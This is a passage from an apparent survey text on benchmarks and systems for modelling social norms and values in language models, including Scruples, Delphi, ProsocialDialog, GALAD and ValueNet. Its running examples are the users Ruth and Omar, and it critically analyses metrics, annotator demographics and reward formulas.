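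The last column is still useful to developers. If an agent works in a setting with a few known rules, such as a restaurant kitchen, writing them into its instructions may be more reliable than hoping it will infer them.

### Scoring the disagreement

In the *Scruples* benchmark (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), disagreement is part of the correct answer. The benchmark contains the full text of 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum from which Forbes and colleagues took only the titles, and 626,714 verdicts from forum members. In each verdict, a member blames the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information. In one story, the author tells a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and closes the door before he can speak. A friend considers this rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesperson.

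A model must predict what share of the votes each verdict received. The score is the cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

*cross-entropy = −Σ pⱼ ln qⱼ*

Here *pⱼ* is the share of voters who chose verdict *j*, and *qⱼ* is the share that the model predicted. With only two verdicts, the case of 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals gives these scores:

| Predicted approval | Predicted disapproval | Names the majority view? | Cross-entropy |
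|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Yes | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | No | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.98 |

The model that predicts 90% approval is right about the majority but scores worse than one that predicts an even split, because it predicts a small minority where there is a large one. Predicting the exact split still gives a loss of 0.67, because the loss cannot reach zero when people disagree. Researchers therefore need a target other than zero.

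Lourie and colleagues estimate this target with a method they call BEST. It estimates the score of an oracle given the probability that a random member of the community would choose each verdict, but not the actual votes. These probabilities can't be observed directly, and the typical anecdote has only eight votes, so BEST combines each anecdote's votes with the general pattern of disagreement in the dataset to get a range of plausible probabilities. It then averages the oracle's score over that range. In simulations with a known true value, the estimate was off by 0.1% for data resembling the anecdotes and by about 1% with only three votes per item.

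The best model at launch scored 1.030, compared with a best possible score of 0.742. Predicting equal shares for all five verdicts would score 1.609, but most of the model's advantage over that baseline could come from matching how common each verdict is on the forum. More than half of all votes blame the other person and another 30% blame the author, so a program that ignored the stories and always predicted the overall shares would score roughly 1.13.

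The models did much better on a simpler task, predicting how workers would compare the ethics of two briefly described actions. For example, all five workers thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best model scored 0.566, where lower is better. The estimated best possible score was 0.498, and predicting an even split every time would score 0.693. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had learned basic ethical judgments and that the long stories were the main difficulty.

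A predicted split doesn't show how confident the model is in it. A prediction of 50% approval could mean that the model is confident people are evenly divided, or that it can't tell whether everyone approves or nobody does. To distinguish these cases, Lourie and colleagues changed the model's last layer to produce a positive number for each verdict instead of a share. The ratio between the numbers gives the expected split, and their total size shows how confident the model is in it. For example, outputs of 60 and 40 mean a confident prediction of 60–40, while 0.6 and 0.4 give the same expected split with very little confidence. An agent replying to Omar could tell him that people disagree about leaving a family firm if the prediction is confident, but otherwise it should admit that it doesn't know what people think.

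### Beating people at predicting the average

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate each scenario's average rating.

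GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. Part of GPT-4.5's advantage could have come from using decimals, but it still did better than 553 of the 555 participants when the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers.

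However, the models had to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own. Suppose that, of the 50 people judging Omar's situation, the 30 who approve give it an 8 and the 20 who disapprove give it a 3. The average is 6. A model that predicts 6 is exactly right and scores better than all 50 people, who are each two or three points away, even though its answer matches nobody's rating.

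Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison. They argue that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared norm as they perceive it, so a rating far from the average reflects a less accurate perception. This is convincing for belching in a lift but less so for praying aloud on a bus, where a low rating may reflect what the person thinks of public prayer. Asking people to estimate the average as well would have made the comparison fairer.

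The result is still good evidence that models can predict everyday American norms well. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings, but some of its errors were large. It estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4, and 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. Different models' errors were also correlated, so when a developer checks one model's estimates against another's, both may be wrong in the same way.

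### Whose judgments are the standard

An average or majority label depends on who the annotators are. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, each labelled by 50 annotators from a pool of 100. According to demographics supplied by the collection's creators, all the annotators lived in the United States, 83 were white, two were Black, 62 had a bachelor's degree, and only 11 were aged 50 or over.

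The researchers asked 11 language models the collection's question about anticipated agreement, with the same five bands as possible answers. For each demographic group, they counted the steps between each model's answer and the group's most common answer. If a group's most common answer is "75–90%" and the model answers "50%", the distance is one step.

Nine of the 11 models were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to people earning under $30,000. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models align best with younger, wealthier adults, but the evidence on wealth is mixed. The groups are also small, with only 15 annotators in the $75,000 to $100,000 band, so a few different people could have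 changed the ranking.

The format of the question also made a large difference. On rules from r/confessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.73 steps from the most common human answer with a plain question, but only 0.61 when the question included a table describing the options. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table increased the distance from 0.77 to 1.18. Refusals counted as the maximum distance of four steps. Some were odd, such as Llama-3.1-405B declining to estimate how many people agree that sex between married couples is normal.

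These distances compare people's guesses about public opinion, not their own opinions. A model that resembles younger annotators matches their beliefs about what people think, which may differ from their own moral views. The annotators also disagreed with each other, scoring −0.03 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The most common answer to "how many people would agree?" is therefore a weak standard, even without considering which group it came from.

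The annotators of other benchmarks have similarly narrow backgrounds. Hendrycks and colleagues did ask annotators in India to take the commonsense part of ETHICS, and those annotators agreed with 93.9% of the labels. But the researchers had deliberately chosen uncontroversial topics, so this figure probably overstates how much people from different cultures agree about ordinary life.

In *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) tested models on norms from a single country, Iran. They used a language model to draft 2,100 norms, then removed poor ones and added new ones, ending with 1,699. Each norm has a setting and, where relevant, details such as gender or religion. Three Iranian annotators labelled every norm as expected, normal (tolerated but not necessarily preferred) or taboo, and the majority label became the correct answer. For example,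 introducing an unmarried partner to a traditional family is taboo.

The researchers scored six models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model both for finding the cases that carry a label and for not applying the label to others. GPT-4o, which they considered the most reliable model, got these scores for each correct label when the question was in English and mentioned Iran:

| Type of norm | Taboo | Expected | Normal | Weighted average |
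|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Specific to Iran | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

Saffari and colleagues take GPT-4o's lower average on Iran-specific norms as evidence that it struggles with Iranian culture, but the gap within each label is only two to four points. The averages differ by more partly because about 36% of the Iran-specific norms are labelled "normal", compared with 27% of the general ones, and GPT-4o did poorly on that label throughout. Its most consistent weakness was recognising what people merely tolerate. The human annotators also found this hard, and agreed far less on "normal" than on "taboo".

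Individual mistakes show gaps in cultural knowledge. GPT-4o labelled travelling abroad without a spouse's permission as expected, while the annotators considered it taboo for women. It also treated reading the Quran as expected of non-Muslims in Iran. The answer key has limits too, because it came from three annotators who were all Muslim students living abroad. Two were men, so they could outvote the woman on how women should behave.

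*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests whether models know how societies differ, which evidence from Iran alone cannot show. All three researchers had also worked on the American study in which models beat nearly every participant. They used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

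The models underestimated how much societies differ. Their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Within each scenario, a model's estimates typically had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey averages across societies, where 1 would mean that the estimates rise and fall exactly with the survey. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over behaviour that some find vulgar.

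Asking the models in the local language helped only a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between the two countries' ratings, whether asked in English or Arabic. The survey is limited because most of its participants were university students, but asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings in particular raised its correlation with those ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

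Eriksson and colleagues also left out the society's name to test the models' defaults. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. The ratings were less close to Americans' actual survey answers. So if Omar doesn't mention where his family lives, an agent may judge his situation by its own approximate idea of American norms.

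### From the group to one person

The correct answers in these tests all summarise a group, but they keep different amounts of information about it:

| Test | Standard for a correct answer | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | The motive or reaction that most workers chose | Knowing what is typical, which is close to knowing a norm |
| ETHICS | A label with little disagreement | Knowing a norm, or a typical preference in the utility part |
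| SNIC | The expected object, which won or tied the vote in the original scene | Knowing a norm and applying it |
| Iranian norms | The majority label of three annotators | Knowing a norm |
| Scruples | The split of a community's votes | Predicting a distribution of opinion |
| Galarnyk and colleagues | The most common estimate of how many people agree | Predicting a distribution, judged against guesses about it |
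| Strimling and colleagues | The average rating in the United States | Predicting the centre of a distribution but not its spread |
| Eriksson and colleagues | The average rating in each of 90 societies | Predicting the centre for each society |

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can predict one person's judgment, and predicting distributions well doesn't give a model that ability. A model that has the exact 60–40 split but no information about the individuals can do no better than guess "approve" for all 50 people. It will be wrong about 20 of them, as will a model that has only the majority view. An agent that has the split can tell Omar that a sizeable minority would disapprove, which is more honest than reporting a consensus, but it still has no information about which side Omar is on.

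To test whether a model can predict one person's answers, researchers would have to keep each participant's answers together, show the model some of them, and score it on the rest. Models of individual annotators make this kind of prediction. Some of the data for such a test already exists. Strimling and colleagues have 50 ratings from each participant, but they used them only to measure how far people were from the average.

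Even then, the test would measure what a person approves of, which can differ from what they want for themselves. Omar might rate leaving a family firm as acceptable and still prefer to stay, because he values a steady income more than his independence.

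## Guiding a dialogue agent by general social norms

In 2021 and 2022, researchers tried three ways of using collected norms to guide AI systems. They used a separate model to judge actions, rules of thumb to shape the wording of replies, and a model of norms to make an agent less likely to choose harmful actions. General-purpose language models can now do much of this work. The older systems are still worth studying because their steps are separate, which makes it easier to see where norms affect the system's behavior and what can go wrong.

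### Delphi: a separate model that judges actions

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a language model that predicts how people would judge an everyday action. It outputs "It's good" for "helping a friend" and "It's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". A dialogue agent could send Delphi a description of what it is about to recommend and use the prediction to decide whether to go ahead.

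To train Delphi, Jiang and colleagues merged five datasets into Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that is separate from the later NormBank. They used Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, Scruples and the short everyday scenarios from ETHICS, and added a corpus of offensive social media posts so that Delphi would learn to recognise prejudice. Social Chemistry supplied about 87% of the examples.

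The merged collection has two main formats. In the free-form format, Delphi receives an action, sometimes with a situation or goal, and returns a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "It's rude". "Discretionary" means the choice is up to the individual. Jiang and colleagues also reworded actions as questions, such as "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?"

In the yes/no format, Delphi receives a complete judgment and agrees or disagrees with it. The researchers made false judgments by reversing Social Chemistry's rules. For example, they turned "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" into a statement that doing so is wrong, to which the correct answer is "No, it's ok". In a much smaller set of examples, taken from Scruples, Delphi compares two actions.

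Merging the datasets to train Delphi kept the judgment in each Social Chemistry rule but discarded the worker's estimate of how many people would agree with the rule. A rule that half the population rejects therefore produces the same kind of training example as one that nearly everyone accepts.

The next table gives the percentage of correct labels for Delphi and for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common label.

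| Task | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 without examples | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Free-form: bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Yes/no: agree or disagree | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |

Jiang and colleagues report that human raters accepted an average of 92.8% of Delphi's written verdicts across the two formats. When GPT-3 had 30 examples to learn from, raters accepted 82.8% of its written verdicts. This ten-point gap is a fairer comparison than the headline one, 92.8% for Delphi against 60.2% for GPT-3, because the 60.2% is GPT-3's average score on two-way labels with no examples.

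The first row of the table matters most for an agent that gives advice because it separates what people approve of from what they leave to the individual. Delphi got this distinction wrong in about one case in five.

Delphi adjusted to context fairly well. It labeled mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". On 259 hand-written cases of this kind, it was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the better of two versions of GPT-3.

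However, irrelevant details could also change Delphi's output. It labelled practising the drums acceptable at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. It even labelled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs", and Jiang and colleagues suggest that phrases which usually accompany good actions can distort its output. It labelled eating with the left hand in India acceptable, although people there consider this unclean. Ziems and colleagues, who built NormBank, found that Delphi labelled asking about someone's sex life inappropriate, although a doctor may need to ask during a check-up.

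To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original contradictions may therefore reflect the fact that poor people are often denied their rights. The researchers also trained a new version on corrected answers to questions from users of Delphi's public website, which roughly halved the errors on the original wording.

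### Does Delphi describe or prescribe?

Talat and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that training a model of morality on crowdsourced judgments without an ethical framework is a category error and can harm society. Delphi's answers are worded as moral prescriptions even though the judgments it was trained on are descriptive data.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes moral opinions without endorsing them. They compared it to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without prescribing the majority view. They said that treating Delphi's answers as binding would require further arguments, which they did not offer, and they opposed using it for real decisions.

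Jiang and colleagues also defended learning from examples. They argued that because people haven't agreed on general principles of morality, scientists who built a set of principles into a model would be imposing their own. They instead followed the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for patterns in them.

The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey report normally describes who took part and gives the share of people who chose each answer, while Delphi gives only a single verdict. Jiang and colleagues could have trained it to produce estimates such as "about 70% of American crowdworkers would call this rude", which would be clearly descriptive.

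The human rights test is also hard to reconcile with a purely descriptive aim. If many people hold a prejudice, an accurate description of their opinions would include it, but the researchers counted such prejudices as errors and tried to remove them. They acknowledge that the test is prescriptive and, following Rawls's later work, argue that principles of justice should correct common opinion where it is unjust. This is reasonable, but it requires somebody to choose the principles.

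A researcher can treat Delphi's answer "It's bad" as data about public opinion, but if a dialogue agent withholds advice because of that answer, it is using the answer as a prescription. Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi to guide another model's output. A story-writing model proposed five next sentences, and their program favoured the one that Delphi rated most acceptable.

### Attaching rules to a chatbot's replies

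A verdict such as "It's bad" gives an agent little help with wording a reply, but a rule of thumb can identify what is wrong. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) collects rules of thumb that apply to chatbots' answers. The researchers selected 217,700 questions containing moral and subjective vocabulary from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. They had three chatbots answer each question, then removed answers that were unclear, irrelevant or without moral content.

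The researchers then took a random sample of the remaining exchanges. Three workers read each sampled exchange independently, and each wrote one rule of thumb about it. They recorded whether the chatbot's answer followed the rule, how many people worldwide would agree with the rule, and how serious it would be to break it. They also wrote a new answer that followed the rule or was neutral. The corpus contains 99,000 different rules for 38,000 exchanges.

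The rules for one exchange can conflict. In one example, a chatbot says it smokes marijuana to relax and that this helps its anxiety. The answer breaks the rules "It is bad to use harmful substances" and "Breaking the law is wrong". But it follows the rule "It's okay to try recreational drugs" and another that people should be free to use any medical treatment that works. Delphi would return one verdict, while the corpus keeps all four rules. Ziems and colleagues present them as explanations of how some people might judge the answer, and warn against treating them as moral advice.

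They also asked the workers about their politics, unlike the makers of most earlier collections. Only 25% leaned conservative, and these workers wrote 22% of the annotations. Liberal workers put more weight on care and fairness than on the other moral foundations, while conservative workers weighted the foundations more evenly. A different group of workers might therefore have written different rules for the same answers.

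Ziems and colleagues trained language models to write rules for new exchanges. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the best model's rules an average relevance of 4.02, almost the same as the 4.03 for human-written rules. But nearly 28% of the model's rules were irrelevant, so an agent that relied on them would often correct its answer for the wrong reason.

Training on short situations was not enough for this task. GPT-2 trained on Social Chemistry produced well-formed rules only 64% of the time, compared with at least 82% when trained on the new corpus. Conversations also create problems that isolated sentences don't have. "I discovered how much I love my sister" is harmless by itself, but not as an answer to a question about one's latest romantic interest.

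### Using rules to write a reply

Chatbots in 2022 often agreed with whatever users told them. When a user wrote "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", GPT-3 and two other models condoned it. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents 58,000 conversations for teaching agents to respond more constructively.

The conversations begin with questionable statements based on Social Chemistry, ETHICS and the corpus of offensive posts that Delphi also learned from. GPT-3 wrote the badly behaved speaker's lines, partly to spare workers from inventing harmful remarks. Workers wrote the replies. For each reply, they chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb and then tried to guide the other speaker towards following them. Their instructions, which drew on research in psychology and communication, were to ask questions before criticising, show empathy and suggest a better alternative.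 Other workers checked the conversations for incoherent or rude lines, and the researchers had 13.9% of them redone after the first check.

Annotators also labelled GPT-3's lines as casual, needing caution, or needing human intervention, as in a medical emergency. Kim and colleagues used all this material to train two models, Canary and Prost:

*Canary: P(safety label, rules | conversation)*

*Prost: P(rule, reply | conversation)*

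Canary assigns a safety label and, unless the conversation is casual, writes relevant rules. Prost writes its own rule and then a reply based on that rule. Developers can also give Canary's rules to another language model. Because Canary is separate from the model that writes the replies, developers can update it when norms change without retraining that model. The best version of Canary started from Delphi and chose the correct label 77% of the time, compared with 73% for a model without Delphi's training.

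Human raters compared Prost's replies with those of other models in 400 conversations. They preferred Prost to GPT-3 in 75% of comparisons and GPT-3 to Prost in 11%, with the rest tied. However, as Kim and colleagues note, Prost had trained on similar conversations and GPT-3 had not. The raters also compared Prost with a version that wrote replies without first writing a rule. They preferred the version with rules in 30% of comparisons and the version without them in 22%, and had no preference in 48%. Most of Prost's advantage over GPT-3 therefore seems to have come from training on example replies rather than from writing a rule first.

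The rules made more difference when Prost replied to toxic posts from Reddit. It disagreed with the post in 39% of its replies when it had a rule, compared with 15% when it didn't. An automatic classifier also marked more of the replies it wrote with a rule as offensive (19% rather than 6%), probably because rejecting an insult often means repeating some of its words.

Canary sometimes generated irrelevant rules or flagged casual conversations as problems, which could lead an agent to lecture users who had done nothing wrong. Nearly all the workers were American, and most were white and leaned liberal, so some users would also find the rules debatable.

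### Making harmful actions less likely

An agent that does things for people needs norms for its actions as well as its words. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues studied this problem in text adventure games, where a player reads a description of a scene and types a command. These games often reward bad behaviour. In *Zork1*, for example, an agent can earn points while breaking into a house and stealing from it.

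Their agent, GALAD, plays the 25 games in Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. The benchmark labels actions as good or bad, records whether they affect the player or others, and rates how serious they are. The labels don't depend on what happened earlier in the game, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed workers 210 labelled moments in context, they agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time, but with the full label only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore ignored the severity ratings when they measured harm.

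At each step of *Zork1* there are about 100 trillion possible commands, far too many to check one by one. GALAD uses a small language model to suggest a short list of commands, and a second network chooses among them. Norms influence only which commands are suggested. The small model learns from records of other games, and Delphi's estimate that an action is bad determines how much each example counts:

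*loss = λ × (1 − P(bad)) × (−log P(action | context))*

Here λ is a constant. The last factor is the ordinary training loss, which makes recorded actions more likely, and the middle factor weakens this effect for actions that Delphi considers bad. Suppose that players in a certain kind of scene take a painting half the time and look around the other half. If the model learns the weighted examples perfectly, it will suggest these actions with the following probabilities:

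| Action | Share of recorded actions | Delphi's P(bad) | Weight | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the painting | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Look around | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

The second network estimates how many points each suggested command will eventually earn and favours the one with the highest estimate. It receives no information about norms, so if taking the painting is among the suggested commands and is worth many points, GALAD will probably take it. GALAD doesn't use Delphi during play because running such a large model at every step would be too slow.

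Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD behaved harmfully 25% less often than strong alternatives of the time and improved on the previous best task performance by 4%. An agent can therefore become less harmful without getting worse at its task, at least in these games. But the measure of harm depends on labels that workers often disputed, and the small model can repeat Delphi's mistakes. If Delphi wrongly rates an action as bad, GALAD will rarely try it.

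### What general-purpose models have replaced

Researchers built these systems when general-purpose models were poor at judging everyday behaviour. When given no examples, GPT-3 was worse at telling bad actions from other actions than a program that always gave the same answer. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models needed explicit moral teaching.

The need for separate norm models was already shrinking in 2022. Kim and colleagues found that Instruct GPT-3, which had extra training in following instructions, wrote better replies than the original GPT-3 on all five criteria. The original matched Instruct GPT-3's overall quality only when given Canary's rules. Since then, Strimling and colleagues have found that general-purpose models can predict everyday American norms, and Zhang and colleagues have found that such models can recover norms from stories, both with little or no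 special preparation.

A developer today could ask one general-purpose model to judge a situation, list the relevant norms and write the reply, without training separate models such as Delphi, Canary and Prost. Some companies also write documents describing how their assistants should behave. An advantage of separate models is that a developer can inspect a rule before it reaches the user and replace it if it is wrong.

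### The same guidance for Ruth and Omar

Suppose Ruth and Omar both ask an agent about leaving the family firm to start a business, and the agent sends this action to Delphi. If Delphi returns "It's okay", the agent passes the same verdict to both of them. Neither finds it very helpful, because Ruth may not care whether others approve and Omar wants to know whether the risk is worth taking.

Adding facts could change Delphi's answer. If Omar mentions that he has no savings, Delphi might answer "It's irresponsible", but Ruth would get the same answer if she had no savings either. If Omar writes that he values security above everything else, Delphi would predict how people would judge someone who says this and leaves anyway, rather than weigh the risk as Omar would.

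An agent with Canary and Prost might not use a rule here, since asking for career advice is ordinary and Canary should label it casual. But suppose Canary labels the question as needing caution and generates the rule "You shouldn't quit a job without a plan". The agent might then ask Ruth and Omar how they would pay their bills in the first year. Both models receive only the conversation, so if Ruth and Omar ask identical questions, every possible reply is equally likely for both of them. They could still see different wording, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, but the difference would not reflect their values.

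The Moral Integrity Corpus comes closer to offering Ruth and Omar a choice. If three workers read an answer that encouraged leaving, one might write "You should make your own choices in life", another "It is good to support your family's business", and the third "You shouldn't give up a steady income lightly". The first rule suits Ruth and the last suits Omar. But the corpus labels each rule only with things like how many people agree with it and how serious it is to break it, and these labels are the same for every user. An agent that picked the most widely accepted rule would therefore give Ruth and Omar the same one. Kim and colleagues recognised a related problem in their own work, and left the effects of guiding people by rules that don't match their values to future research.

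## ValueNet: scoring what is said against ten values

A norm collection can record that many people disapprove of quitting a job without a plan. To explain why quitting might trouble Omar more than Ruth, an agent would also need to represent that it threatens security and serves self-direction. Qiu and colleagues built ValueNet to provide this information. They hoped it would help agents estimate a user's value priorities and guide what the agents themselves say.

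ValueNet contains 21,374 everyday situations, each labelled for its effect on one of the ten Schwartz values. The researchers used it to train a value function, a model that takes a text and returns a score for each value. They then used the scores to train a chatbot to speak in character and to help another model recognise emotions.

### From keywords to labels

Qiu and colleagues took the situations from Social Chemistry 101, which they searched for words connected with each value. They started with words from Schwartz's definitions, such as "freedom" and "curious" for self-direction, and added related words from an online word-finding tool and from a model of which words appear in similar contexts. People then checked the lists.

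A keyword search is better at finding situations that name a value than those that involve one without naming it. For example, it could easily miss "Leaving my dad's company to open a café," which involves both freedom and security but mentions neither.

Four crowdworkers read each situation with the definition of one value and said whether the situation promotes the value, hinders it or is unrelated to it. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed a test based on 100 examples that two doctoral students had labelled identically. Qiu and colleagues converted the answers to +1, −1 and 0. They call this number the situation's utility, because people who care about the value should find a situation with a higher number more desirable.

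The workers agreed 64.9% of the time. This corresponds to 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers then kept only the examples on which at least three of the four workers gave the same answer. Suppose that workers judge how leaving a family firm affects benevolence:

| Workers' answers | Kept? | Label |
|---|---|---|
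| Four say "hinders" | Yes | −1 |
| Three say "hinders", one says "unrelated" | Yes | −1 |
| Two say "hinders", two say "promotes" | No | None |
| Two say "hinders", one "promotes", one "unrelated" | No | None |

All four patterns are plausible. One worker may think that leaving lets the relatives down, another that it spares them years of resentment, and a third that it has nothing to do with kindness. The filter removes situations that people interpret differently, and it hides the dissenting vote when three workers outnumber one. *Whose Values?* (2025) criticises ValueNet and similar work for assuming that every text has one true value label. This is a particular problem for an agent that serves individuals, because Ruth and Omar may disagree about which values a situation involves as well as how much those values matter.

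Qiu and colleagues also released an "augmented" version of ValueNet, in which they restored examples with less agreement and labelled them "unrelated". This confuses disagreement with irrelevance. If two workers say that leaving the firm hinders benevolence and two say that it promotes benevolence, all four consider benevolence relevant.

### The value function

For a situation *s*, the value function returns ten scores between −1 and 1:

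*V(s) = [V_security(s), V_power(s), V_achievement(s), ..., V_tradition(s)]*

For example, "I quit my steady job to open a shop" might score −0.9 for security, +0.8 for self-direction and close to 0 for tradition. To get these scores, the program runs the model ten times on the same sentence, each time with a marker in front that names a different value. In training, most versions of the model minimise the squared difference between score and label:

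*loss = (score − label)²*

This loss makes a score of zero ambiguous. If the model cannot determine whether a situation promotes or hinders security, the safest prediction is 0, halfway between the two labels. It also predicts 0 when security is irrelevant. An agent that treats 0 as "irrelevant" could therefore overlook a value that matters a great deal.

To measure accuracy, Qiu and colleagues rounded each score to the nearest label and tested the models on 2,138 examples. The table also gives the F1 score for each label, as in the test of Iranian norms.

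| Model | Accuracy | F1, hinders | F1, unrelated | F1, promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 58% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 61% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DistilBERT | 60% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 55% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| BART | 67% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

BERT, a language model that uses context, scores only three points higher than fastText, a much simpler program that relies mainly on which words occur. This may be partly because the examples were selected by keyword, which guarantees that they contain informative words. BERT's predictions also tend towards zero, as expected from its loss. It found only 39% of the situations that promote a value, and fewer than half of its "unrelated" answers were correct. These results are for examples on which workers agreed, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary conversation.

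BART's figures contradict each other. Qiu and colleagues attribute its high accuracy to training it as a classifier, with a separate output for each label. But its F1 of zero for "hinders" means it never correctly identified a situation that hinders a value. The other models' results imply such situations make up about half of the test, so a model that missed them all could be right only about half the time. The columns may be misaligned. Classifiers usually number their outputs 0, 1 and 2, and if somebody read outputs 0 and 1 as the labels 0 and +1, the result for "hinders" would appear under "unrelated" and nothing would appear under "hinders". BART could then be the best of the five models, but the published table doesn't establish this.

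Accuracy also differs between values. BERT was right 60% of the time about tradition but only 35% about power, close to the 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random. Balancing the dataset by reducing the number of benevolence examples raised accuracy on power to 41%. Power includes wealth and control over resources, so this weakness could affect conversations about money, such as Omar's.

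### Rewarding replies that fit a persona

Qiu and colleagues first used the value function on Persona-Chat, a collection of about 11,000 conversations. Each speaker has a persona, described in at least five sentences such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children", and a model must continue the conversation in character.

They first trained a chatbot on the human conversations in the ordinary way. They then alternated this training with REINFORCE, a method in which the model writes its own replies and receives a reward *R* for them. In its standard form, the method minimises this loss:

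*loss = −R × log P(reply | conversation, persona)*

A positive reward makes the reply more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger number has a stronger effect. The reward is meant to be high when the replies express the same values as the persona. A program calculates it as follows:

1. It scores every persona sentence and every reply with the value function, and normalises the scores so that a match between two sentences always lies between −1 and 1.
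2. It compares each reply with each persona sentence by multiplying their scores value by value and adding up the products. It keeps the highest result, *r*, and notes which persona sentence produced it.
3. It gives each persona sentence a counter, *γ*, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every reply that matches this sentence best.
4. It combines the matches into one reward:

*R = (1/N) × Σ sign(r) × |r|^(sign(r) × γ)*

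Here *N* is the number of persona sentences, the sum runs over the replies, and *sign(r)* is 1 for a positive match and −1 for a negative one.

Suppose the persona sentence "I love taking my friends skiing" scores 0.8 for stimulation, 0.6 for benevolence and 0 for the other values, and the reply "I plan to ski this weekend" scores 1 for stimulation and 0 for the others. Their match is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

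Suppose a persona has two sentences and the chatbot writes two replies, each with a best match of 0.8. If the replies match different sentences, both counters are 2, each reply contributes 0.8² = 0.64, and the reward is (0.64 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.64. If both match the same sentence, its counter is 3, each reply contributes 0.8³ = 0.512, and the reward is 0.512. The chatbot therefore gets a higher reward for drawing on different parts of its persona than for mentioning skiing twice.

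For negative matches, the published formula does something strange. The exponent becomes negative, and raising a number below 1 to a negative power makes it larger. With a counter of 2, a single reply contributes the following amounts before the division by *N*:

| Best match *r* | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| −0.1 | −100 |
| −0.5 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 |

A reply that conflicts slightly with the persona is penalized 100 times as heavily as one that contradicts it completely. Qiu and colleagues probably did not intend this. If the exponent for negative matches were 1/γ, a match of −0.1 would contribute −0.32 and a match of −1 would contribute −1, while repeated mismatches would draw a larger penalty. The researchers may have used a corrected formula in their experiments. Negative best matches may also have been rare, because a reply gets one only if it conflicts with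 every sentence in the persona. But if a developer copied the printed formula, a few nearly harmless replies could dominate the training.

### What the reward improved

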